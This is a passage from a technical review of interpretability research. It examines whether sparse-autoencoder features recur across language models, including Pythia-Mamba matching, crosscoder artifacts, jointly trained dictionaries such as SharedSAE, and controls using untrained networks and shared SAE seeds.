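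A single direction would also explain some odd results. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA rises from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues remove shared partners, which might happen if the removal changed which direction comes first. Son and colleagues report 0.03 for features about countries and people combined, well below their shuffled average of 0.13. They suggest that models don't group these two topics together, since nature and people score 0.63. But the 0.03 comes from layers 10 and 19, and the 0.63 comes from layer 10 of both models, so the two results differ in layer as well as topic.

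Shuffling corrects for the size of the group. The random pairings use the same features and the same number of directions, so any effect of having only 24 features appears in both the real and shuffled scores. Emotions score far above their baseline, but the 21 Gemma features for countries do not (p = 0.07). In a second test, Lan and colleagues compared each concept with random groups of the same number of features, and every concept passed.

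Neither baseline measures how many individual pairs are correct. Suppose a group has 12 features for pleasant emotions and 12 for unpleasant ones, and the main direction in each dictionary separates them. Any pairing that matches pleasant with pleasant and unpleasant with unpleasant would score close to 1, even if it paired joy with pride. Random pairings would score far lower. The real groups are also less varied than their names suggest. For example, "free" and "pain" each appear among the strongest activations of four of the 24 Pythia-70m emotion features.

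RSA gives better evidence about the arrangement of a small group because it uses all the distances between the group's features. For the Pythia models, the RSA score is 0.10 for time features and 0.46 for emotion features, but 0.76 for 32 features that respond to the names of months. Months have a natural order, and other researchers have found month features arranged in a circle in several models.

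### How far the geometric evidence reaches

Small text samples weaken these comparisons. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million to match neurons. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in the Gemma sample. If two unrelated features each fire only once, on the same token, their correlation is 1 and they pass the test of sharing a top token. Lan and colleagues found similar scores for Pythia with 90,000 tokens, so the overall pattern doesn't seem to depend on the exact sample, but some of the matched pairs could still be accidental.

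All the model pairs share a tokeniser, and most come from the same family. The similarity between two sizes of Gemma or two versions of Llama could reflect a common training recipe. But it isn't just a by-product of running SAEs on text, since SAEs trained on an untrained copy of Pythia-70m had little in common with those trained on the real model.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

A full distribution of matches is more useful for estimating the share of features that recur than one score for a filtered set. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured this distribution for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and instead carries a running state that it updates with each token. Both models use the same tokeniser and were trained on the Pile, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the architecture than a difference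 between two ordinary model families.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 layers. They compared each Pythia feature with every feature in every Mamba layer over 1 million tokens and recorded the highest Pearson correlation. They did not apply a threshold or exclude features that fire on punctuation. To isolate the effect of architecture, they repeated the comparison, replacing Mamba first with a Pythia model trained from another seed and then with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

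The table shows the average best correlation in each case. The first column is the main experiment, which uses L1 SAEs. The second uses TopK SAEs, and the third uses models with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Pythia features matched with | Main experiment | TopK | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |
| Another Pythia model | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| Other SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |

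More than 55 percent of Pythia features have a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter have one above 0.95. Chance can't explain these matches, even though each feature has nearly 590,000 candidates. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity, the average best correlation almost never exceeded 0.196. Pythia's feed-forward neurons match poorly with the nearest equivalent in Mamba. Their correlations average 0.291, and fewer than 15 percent exceed 0.4.

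Retraining the SAEs on the same model accounts for much of the shortfall from a perfect match. In the main experiment, it lowers the average match score from 1 to 0.806. Changing the model seed as well lowers the score by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. For more than 60 percent of features, the match with Mamba differs by less than 0.05 from the match with the second Pythia model. A study that compared only Pythia with Mamba and attributed every weak match to architecture would therefore greatly overstate architecture's effect.

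The last step of 0.044 is the least certain. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a Pythia feature has twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in another Pythia model, which should make the architectures look more alike. The result also depends on the direction of the search. Mamba features matched with Pythia average 0.74, slightly more than the 0.71 or 0.72 for two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, which are easier to match.

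RWKV-169M, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, is a third architecture and matches less well. The average is 0.61 when matching Pythia features to RWKV features and 0.49 in the other direction. One model may therefore contain most of another's features while having many that the other lacks, and a single percentage for the pair would hide this asymmetry.

The text used for matching also changes the result, even with the same models and SAEs. The average for Pythia and Mamba rises from 0.681 on general text to 0.745 on computer code, while the average for two sets of SAEs on one model stays at 0.806. By this measure, the two architectures look more alike on code.

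Matching features also occur at similar relative depths, as matching neurons do. The best match for a feature in layer l of Pythia is usually around layer 2l of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

### Why some features have weak matches

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with correlations close to 1 are mostly simple features that fire on one token, such as a word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Features with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 tend to be more complex. In one pair with a correlation below 0.4, the Pythia feature responds to particular kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba feature to long words related to books, videos and events. Below 0.2, most features have no clear meaning.

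They propose that complex features correlate less because the two models represent the same theme but differ in how strongly they associate each example with it. Suppose two features fire on exactly the same 1 percent of tokens, and each activation is independently 1 or 9 with equal probability. Their correlation is about 0.6. If such cases are common, a cut-off of 0.7 would reject many features that both models have.

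To test the pattern on more features, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each one from the ten passages that activate it most. Simpler features had better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia model. GPT-4o's ratings are a rough guide, since they account for only 29 percent of the variation in human ratings of complexity, on 64 features, and 17 percent for how consistent a feature is, on 32. The link between complexity and match quality was weaker when only the SAE changed, so some of the weak matches for complex features may reflect real differences between the models, and not just the way correlation treats uneven activations.

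Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture, because weak correlation has several possible causes. A weakly correlated feature may be absent from Mamba, present with different strengths, or present but missed by the SAE. The features with no clear meaning could also be noise from training the SAE or the model.

### Unrelated families with different tokenisers

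*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares models with different tokenisers by matching stretches of text instead of single tokens. Each stretch, or window, ends at the first point where all the tokenisers have a token boundary, and the method records each model's activations at its last token in the window. If one tokeniser splits "Wednesday" into "Wed" and "nesday" while another keeps it whole, the window ends after the full word.

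They apply this to four base models of about 1 billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Their main aim is to train one dictionary for all four, but for comparison they also train a separate TopK SAE on each model and match the features afterwards. They match each feature to the one it correlates with most strongly, even if several features share the same match, so a one-to-one assignment could not score higher.

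Ognev and colleagues report that features of the shared dictionary correlate 1.8 times as strongly between models as features matched afterwards. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the typical correlation of the matched features is at most about 0.56. It is probably this low partly because even SAEs trained separately on the same model differ in many of their features.

The match is weaker than the one between Pythia and Mamba, where Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.643 with TopK SAEs. Changing the architecture but keeping the same tokeniser and training text may therefore matter less than changing the whole family.

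Some of the difference between the two results may come from the method. Wang and colleagues searched every layer of the other model, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer from each, so a feature at a different depth counted as missing. Reading activations only at the end of each window also misses those in the middle of a word that one tokeniser splits. The models also differ in training data, design and tokeniser all at once, so the lower correlation can't be attributed to any one of these.

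## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Training one dictionary on the activations of several models avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards. Feature 500, for example, is the same unit in every model by construction, although each model has its own decoder vector for it.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs several activation vectors at once. These can come from different layers of one model or from different models. If a_m(x) is the activation vector of model m on input x, the feature activations and the reconstructions are

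$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^{m}_{\text{enc}}\,a_m(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_m(x) = W^{m}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{m}_{\text{dec}}$$

There is only one list of feature activations f, and each model's decoder turns it into a reconstruction of that model's activations. The models therefore don't need a common coordinate system, or even the same number of dimensions. Training minimises

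$$\sum_m \lVert a_m - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^{\,m} \rVert$$

where d_i^m is the decoder vector of feature i in model m. If a model has no use for a feature, a long decoder vector would add to its penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the vector should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compare the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors to decide which models have it. For a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as

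$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

They call a feature shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. A feature with a decoder length of 1 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model has a Δ of 0.6. If the base length is 0.2, Δ is 0.9.

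Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features separated clearly into those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific features, so roughly 99 percent were shared, though the fine-tuned model had started from the base model's weights.

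The decoder vectors of almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. But for a few thousand features, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these features represent in a new way. The features still count as shared because a crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it.

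Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tend to share features. One group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The middle layers split into one group for the smallest model and one for the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop different features there. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

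### Shared features that look model-specific

A decoder vector can also shrink to zero in a model that does have the feature. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

One problem, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, is that a concept shared by both models can appear as two model-specific features. If the concept is equally strong in both models, a single shared feature with an activation of 1 and decoder lengths of 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, one for each model, give the same reconstruction and also have a total penalty of 2, so the training objective does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine of 1.

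Lindsey and colleagues also considered a penalty that favours the shared feature. It replaces the sum of the decoder lengths with the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the penalty for the shared feature to √2 but leaves the total for the two separate ones at 2. They recommend it only where finding model-specific features isn't important. The choice of penalty therefore affects how readily a crosscoder represents features as shared, even for the same pair of models.

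The other problem, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in one model. Suppose a feature contributes s to a model's activations whenever it fires, and no other feature overlaps with it. Reconstructing a contribution of size n gives a loss of (s − n)² + λn, which is lowest at n = s − λ/2, or at n = 0 if s ≤ λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model is reconstructed at 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Its Δ is therefore 1, even though the base model has the feature at 30 percent of its strength in the chat model.

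To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They calculate the scale β at which it fits best:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the example, the ratio is 0.3 if the feature has the same direction in both models. They then repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. With decoupling, the feature appears in the reconstruction because other features represent it, while with shrinkage it appears in the error.

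Minder and colleagues applied this test to crosscoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. A crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. They saw similar effects in two Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

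BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage because it doesn't penalise decoder length. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take up two places in the limited set of active features, while a shared feature takes up one. Both effects make its chat-only features more trustworthy, but the second also means that BatchTopK rewards shared features.

Minder and colleagues checked the result against the models' behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, passed the sum through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the half with the higher Δ closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each response, and the other half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, a higher Δ did not predict a larger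 effect, but the scaling test did identify the features with large effects.

The scaling test is hard to apply to separately trained models. The test checks for the chat model's decoder vector in the base model's activations, which makes sense only because fine-tuning largely preserves the coordinate system. Researchers would first have to estimate the feature's direction in the second model if the two models had unrelated coordinates. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs.

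There are further reasons to be careful with model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that these features tend to fire more often and to be more polysemantic than shared ones. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The features specific to one version were reproducible across seeds (apparently the crosscoder's), but removing them caused no more task-specific damage than removing random features of similar size. When both inputs were identical and came from the same model, none of their 12 crosscoders produced model-specific features, so the method does not produce false differences between identical inputs.

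### One dictionary for four model families

Crosscoders can also compare models from different families if the researcher first aligns their tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this in 2026 to find differences between models. A standard crosscoder needs input from every model because its encoder adds those inputs together. Some other methods aim for a dictionary that works with any one of the models alone.

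Two other joint methods came from research on image and multimodal models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary on several networks. For each batch, a randomly chosen network supplies the feature activations, and the decoders must reconstruct every network's activations from them, so the dictionary also works with one network alone. *SPARC* (2025) adds up the networks' feature activations and keeps the same TopK set for all of them, so it needs all the networks to select features even after training. It also requires one network's feature activations to reconstruct another's input. Both methods directly force the networks to share features. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which a learned gate divides the features into a shared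 group and a private group for each model.

Ognev and colleagues developed SharedSAE and trained it on four language models: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same feature indices. In half of the training steps, the method scales each model's vector of feature activations to the same length, so that a model with large activations doesn't dominate, then adds the vectors and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. In the other half, the method selects features for all four models using one randomly chosen model's activations, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's selected activations must then reconstruct its own residual stream and, after rescaling, those of the other three models.

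The table compares this dictionary's explained variance with that of separate SAEs and the other joint methods, which Ognev and colleagues trained on the same data. For SharedSAE and SPARC, features were selected separately for each model.

| Method | Average over four models | Gemma-3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
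| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

One dictionary can therefore replace four with little loss of reconstruction. The crosscoder's poor average is partly due to Gemma-3. Without Gemma-3, the crosscoder averages 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the separate SAEs.

To find out how many models use a feature, Ognev and colleagues count the tokens n_m on which each model m selects it alone, and calculate

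$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

A feature scores 4 if all four models select it equally often and 1 if only one model selects it. If one model selects it 300 times and the others 100 times each, it scores 3. Most SharedSAE features score close to 4.

Models could use a feature equally often but on different tokens, so Ognev and colleagues also compared the selections token by token. Each model chose 128 features per token, and on average 59 of these were the same in all four models. This overlap would result if each of the other three models independently had a 77 percent chance of choosing any feature that the first model chose. The activations of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models. By the earlier ratio of 1.8, features matched after training should have a correlation of only about 0.44.

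### Active-set overlap with a new model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align the models before training the dictionary. They learn a common 3,072-dimensional space for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Each model has a linear map into the space and another out of it, and all four share two small networks that process the vectors further. Training requires each model's vectors to reconstruct its own activations and those of the other models. It also pulls together different models' vectors for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

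Kim and colleagues then freeze the common space and train one TopK SAE on vectors from all four models, without telling it which model each vector came from. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any input. To compare two models, they give both the same text and calculate the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active features, A and B:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

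On 4,096 held-out text positions, the average overlap was between 0.591 and 0.614 for every pair of the four models. Overlap is the number of features two sets share, divided by the number of different features they contain together. Two sets of 32 features with 24 in common contain 40 different features, which gives an overlap of 0.6, so about 75 percent of each model's set recurs in the other's. This is close to the 77 percent estimated for SharedSAE, although the two studies use different models, layers and numbers of active features.

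Two sets of 32 features drawn at random from 32,768 would have an overlap of about 0.0005. This baseline is too low for a real dictionary, because some features fire much more often than others and would appear in both sets even on unrelated texts. Comparing the models on different texts would give a better baseline.

Kim and colleagues then attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, without changing the common space or the SAE. Its overlap with the other four models was between 0.602 and 0.613, no lower than their overlap with one another. But they had trained OLMo's map into the common space to reproduce the average position of the other four models on the same text. Once the vectors are close together, the SAE should give them similar features, even though it had never received activations from OLMo.

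The shared SAE's reconstructions also preserve most of the information the models use to predict the next token. The table shows how much next-token loss increased when Kim and colleagues replaced a model's middle-layer activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction from an SAE trained only on that model, or zeros.

| Model | Shared SAE | Separate SAE | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
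| Llama | 0.268 | 0.090 | 4.823 |
| Qwen3 | 0.349 | 0.061 | 6.794 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 6.579 |
| Falcon3 | 0.189 | 0.082 | 8.682 |
| OLMo | 0.398 | 0.128 | 4.485 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared SAE retains 94 to 99 percent of the separate SAEs' usefulness. That percentage is high partly because it is measured against replacing the activation with zeros, which increases the loss so much. The shared SAE increases the loss two to six times as much as the separate SAEs do.

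### How much of the sharing comes from the objective

A high overlap doesn't show that the models would have developed the same features without joint training. In Kim and colleagues' common space, vectors for the same text are already close together before SAE training begins, so even a dictionary that split the space arbitrarily could assign them similar sets of active features. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the models' spaces are alike than that these 32,768 features are units of each model.

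Joint selection can inflate correlations too. Suppose a method allows a feature to be active only on the same 1 percent of tokens in two models. On those tokens, its activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in each model, and the two models' activations are otherwise unrelated. The correlation over all tokens would be 0.96, almost entirely because the feature is zero on the same tokens. Ognev and colleagues found evidence of this effect. SPARC's features correlated more strongly than SharedSAE's when features were selected jointly for all the models, but less strongly when they were selected separately for each model. They acknowledge that their training also optimises two of their three criteria for sharing, which are agreement on which features are active and on how strongly.

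The overlap of 0.6 applies only to models that had already passed a similarity test. Before training the common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidate models. They kept the four for which the map matched texts correctly at least 98 percent of the time. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, scored below 5 percent. These low scores don't prove that the rejected models have different features, since SharedSAE reconstructs a smaller Gemma-3 model well. The scores could also depend on the layer or on how the map was fitted.

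Still, these failures show that a linear map cannot align every pair of models. It can only combine information already present in the activations, so its success on new text is evidence that the models represent much of the same information in a similarly accessible form. For OLMo, maps fitted on just 10,000 text positions matched 99.6 percent of held-out texts.

The SharedSAE study provides similar evidence from held-out models. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then fitted a new encoder and decoder for the missing one. Its feature activations correlated with those of the other models as strongly as when the dictionary was trained on all four. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the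 dictionary. None of these held-out models influenced the features, so the dictionary can't be a compromise between them and the original models. But their encoders learned from the original models' feature selections, so agreement on which features are active is still part of the training objective.

Descriptions of the features are a more independent test because the training objective doesn't use them. Ognev and colleagues selected descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models, and the average clarity score of these descriptions across all four models was 0.85. That average includes the models where the description reached 0.9, and only 17 percent of the features had such a description. In a separate check, a single description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features.

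The evidence that the features do the same thing in each model is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's effects on the output fit its role, and the scores' correlation between models averaged 0.48. Strengthening the same feature moved all the models towards the same concept, except when the feature detected particular tokens. They conclude that the models align only partly in function.

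To test function, Kim and colleagues translated one model's activation at the last token into another model's space and ran the second model's upper layers on it. The resulting prediction matched the second model's own 72 to 88 percent of the time, well above the rate at which the two models usually agree. But the second model kept its own activations for the earlier tokens, and those could have determined much of the prediction. The test also transferred the whole activation, so it can't show that individual features have the same function.

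A dictionary shared by several models may also fail to recur when researchers retrain it. Ognev and colleagues trained theirs from three dictionary seeds and found that the explained variance differed by at most 0.003 for each model, but they don't report how many features the three dictionaries share. SAEs trained separately on one model can reconstruct about equally well while sharing less than half of their features. Matching features across the three shared dictionaries would show whether joint training finds a more reproducible set of features or selects one of many sets that all the models can use.

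## Whether recurring features reflect the task, the text or the method

Researchers often treat recurrence as evidence that a feature belongs to what the models have learned. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Units in the two models or dictionaries match more often than they would by chance.
- Apart from the task the models learned, the two measurements have nothing in common that could produce these matches.
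- The matching units therefore reflect the learned task.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. Controls support the premise about chance. For example, none of Li's shuffled matches passed the output test.

The premise that the two measurements share only the task is much harder to defend, because they usually also share the text that both models process, the tokeniser and the SAE design, and sometimes the SAE's starting weights. When researchers retrain only the SAE, both dictionaries describe the same model. A feature that recurs could then be peculiar to that model, so this comparison alone can't connect it to the task.

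The task and the text also overlap, because a language model's task is to predict its training text. It is more useful to distinguish properties that any network would pass on, such as which token is present, from properties that a network represents only because training made them useful, such as whether a passage is medical. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps tell the two apart.

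### Interpretable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Another replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. A third kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and randomised everything else.

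A language model wrote explanations for 100 features of each SAE and then used them to judge whether the right tokens were marked in samples of text. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, but the randomised versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

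Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and the explanations' scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore depend on each token keeping the same vector, but in large models they are about as high without training.

The features themselves did differ. To measure how specific a feature is, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

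$$H = -\sum_t \pi_t \ln \pi_t$$

Here π_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured on the texts that activate the feature most. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 20 different tokens has an entropy of 3.0. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers have more abstract features. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

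A random network can pass on such features because multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where z lists the activations of a few features and the columns of D are their directions. After a random weight matrix W, the vector is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the activations z the same. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make data look sparser, even when the input is unstructured noise. They do not determine which of these effects explains their results.

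In chess models, by contrast, other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare elements of text are often meaningful in themselves. For example, "serendipitous" is a rare word that expresses a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

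The formula also shows how features could recur without any learning. If two untrained networks multiply the same input by different random matrices, W₁ and W₂, their feature directions W₁D and W₂D are unrelated, but both networks have the same activations z on every token. Matching features by activation correlation would then give perfect scores. Wang and colleagues' best matches between Pythia and Mamba were mostly features for single words, prefixes or punctuation marks, the kind this explanation fits best.

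### Do the features of untrained networks recur?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on an untrained GPT-2, using the same SAE settings as for the trained model. The share of stable features was far lower than in the trained model, and unstable features dominated over a wide range of cosine cut-offs. The text and the SAE design were therefore not enough to make many features recur. Recurrence across SAE seeds distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, but explanation scores alone would not have done so reliably, because explanations of the untrained network's features could still score highly.

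This is good evidence against the idea that SAEs produce the same features from any activations. But Gerasimov and colleagues used only one untrained network, and its token embeddings were random too. GPT-2 has more than 50,000 tokens, and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so most tokens could not have their own feature. In a trained model, related words have similar vectors, so an SAE can group them together. Without such similarities, each SAE may have grouped the tokens differently. The collapse could therefore come from the random embeddings rather than the untrained later layers. Repeating the test on a network that keeps its trained embeddings, like one of Heap and colleagues' versions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

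Lan and colleagues randomised Pythia-70m but kept its trained embeddings. They trained SAEs on both versions and matched the features by activation correlation. The SAEs reconstructed the two models' activations about equally well, with an average explained variance of 0.71 for the randomised model and 0.75 for the original, but only about 1 percent of feature pairs passed the filters. Those pairs also had very low SVCCA and RSA scores. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects the model's computational structure and not just the sparsity of the text.

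The control's 1 percent looks less striking because only 2 to 4 percent of pairs survived between trained models when their SAEs were also trained on 100 million tokens. For dictionaries of 32,768 features, that is about 330 pairs in the control and 650 to 1,300 between trained models. The filters also remove features for punctuation, spaces and line breaks, which an untrained network could easily pass on.

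Lan and colleagues compared a trained model with an untrained one. Their control tests whether trained models have the same features as untrained ones, but it doesn't measure how often features recur between two untrained models. We need that measurement to test the rival explanation that the text and the architecture alone produce recurrence.

Suppose 30 percent of features match between two trained models and 5 percent match between a trained and an untrained one. If only 2 percent match between two untrained models, nearly all the recurrence depends on training. If instead 25 percent do, the architecture and the text produce almost as much recurrence without training, and the 30 percent would be weak evidence that the features reflect a learned task. The 5 percent rate is compatible with both cases, because training may replace one set of recurring features with another.

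Image models show a similar pattern. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks had some structure in common, but it differed strongly from what trained networks learn. Universality among the trained models correlated at 0.74 with how well they predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain, compared with only 0.06 for the untrained models. However, universality among the untrained models correlated at 0.67 with accuracy in predicting which object people would pick as the odd one out, so structure that recurs without training can still be related to human behaviour.

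The results of Gerasimov and colleagues make a high match rate between two untrained language models unlikely. If the features of SAEs trained with different seeds on the same untrained network match poorly, those of SAEs trained on two different untrained networks should match no better. This evidence is indirect because they matched decoder vectors, while most comparisons between models match activations. Two features that both fire mainly on "the" could have strongly correlated activations even if their decoder vectors differ because each feature also responds to other words.

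*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a related control that needs no SAE, because it looks for features directly in a model's dimensions. In untrained copies of three models, the number of candidate features, out of 175, that reached the required score of 0.75 was zero for Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B and 11 for Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.5 for guessing. The study attributes the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random weights. This supports the view that untrained networks mostly pass on simple properties of tokens, although the study doesn't match features between models.

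### The tokeniser and the training text

When two models share a tokeniser, a feature that fires on one token can recur simply because both models receive that token. Ognev and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing four models with different tokenisers. They found some features that fired on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 held-out tokens and whose 15 strongest activations fell at the same 15 places in the text in all four models. Each of these features corresponds to one word or construction, however the tokenisers divide it.

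A shared set of tokens can't explain these matches, but the text still could, because it contains the same words however each model splits it into tokens. Ognev and colleagues also chose the examples because they showed perfect agreement, and their joint training rewards agreement between models.

Networks trained on different tasks also form similar representations. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies that found them in networks trained on different image collections, with and without labels, and on images and language. If representations stay similar when the task changes, the structure of the data may explain the similarity better than the task does. The review suggests that studying trained networks may ultimately be a way to study the structure of data.

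For language models, the text and the task can both explain why a feature recurs. Grammar and topics are properties of text, and a model learns to represent them because they help it predict the next token. But recurrence can't show that a model needs a feature for its predictions, since two models could both represent a common property of text that has little effect on what they predict. Testing whether a model needs a feature requires removing it and measuring the effect on the output.

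The text used to train the SAE also affects which features appear. Lan and colleagues trained one set of SAEs for Pythia-70m on RedPajama and another on OpenWebText, and found both similarities and differences between the two sets. Paulo and Belrose varied only the seed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so some of the features that recurred in their SAEs may not recur in SAEs trained on other text.

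### A shared SAE seed

Public SAEs can also share a starting seed, as in DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose suspect this inflated the matches between neighbouring layers in that collection.

We can estimate how similar the starting weights alone could make two features. Suppose that two decoder vectors start in the same direction u, and training moves them towards directions w₁ and w₂, which are perpendicular to u and to each other. If each vector still has a cosine of a with its starting direction, the results are

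$$v_1 = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,w_1, \qquad v_2 = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,w_2$$

The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is then a². If a is 0.84, the two features have a cosine of 0.71 and count as a match, even though they learned unrelated things. If a is 0.5, their cosine is 0.25. A shared seed is therefore a serious problem only if training leaves the decoder vectors fairly close to where they started.

Researchers can check for this by counting how many matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. With independent seeds and 16,384 features per dictionary, a matched pair should share an index about once in 16,384 cases.

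Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that matches between layers can have a cause other than shared starting weights. In GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Unstable features depend most on where training starts, so if shared starting weights caused the matches, we would expect unstable features to match at least as often as stable ones.

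The shared seed is also less of a problem for Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They matched features by activation, and the SAEs could not have started from identical weights because the two models' residual streams have different widths.

### Methods that raise the recurrence rate

Researchers can also make features recur by design. The simplest way would be to fix all the decoder vectors in advance, for example to the same 16,384 random directions in every run, and train only the encoder. Every decoder vector would then recur, but the directions would contain no information about the model.

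Practical methods restrict the SAE less severely. Gerasimov and colleagues describe several:

- *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) ties each feature to reference points derived from the training data.
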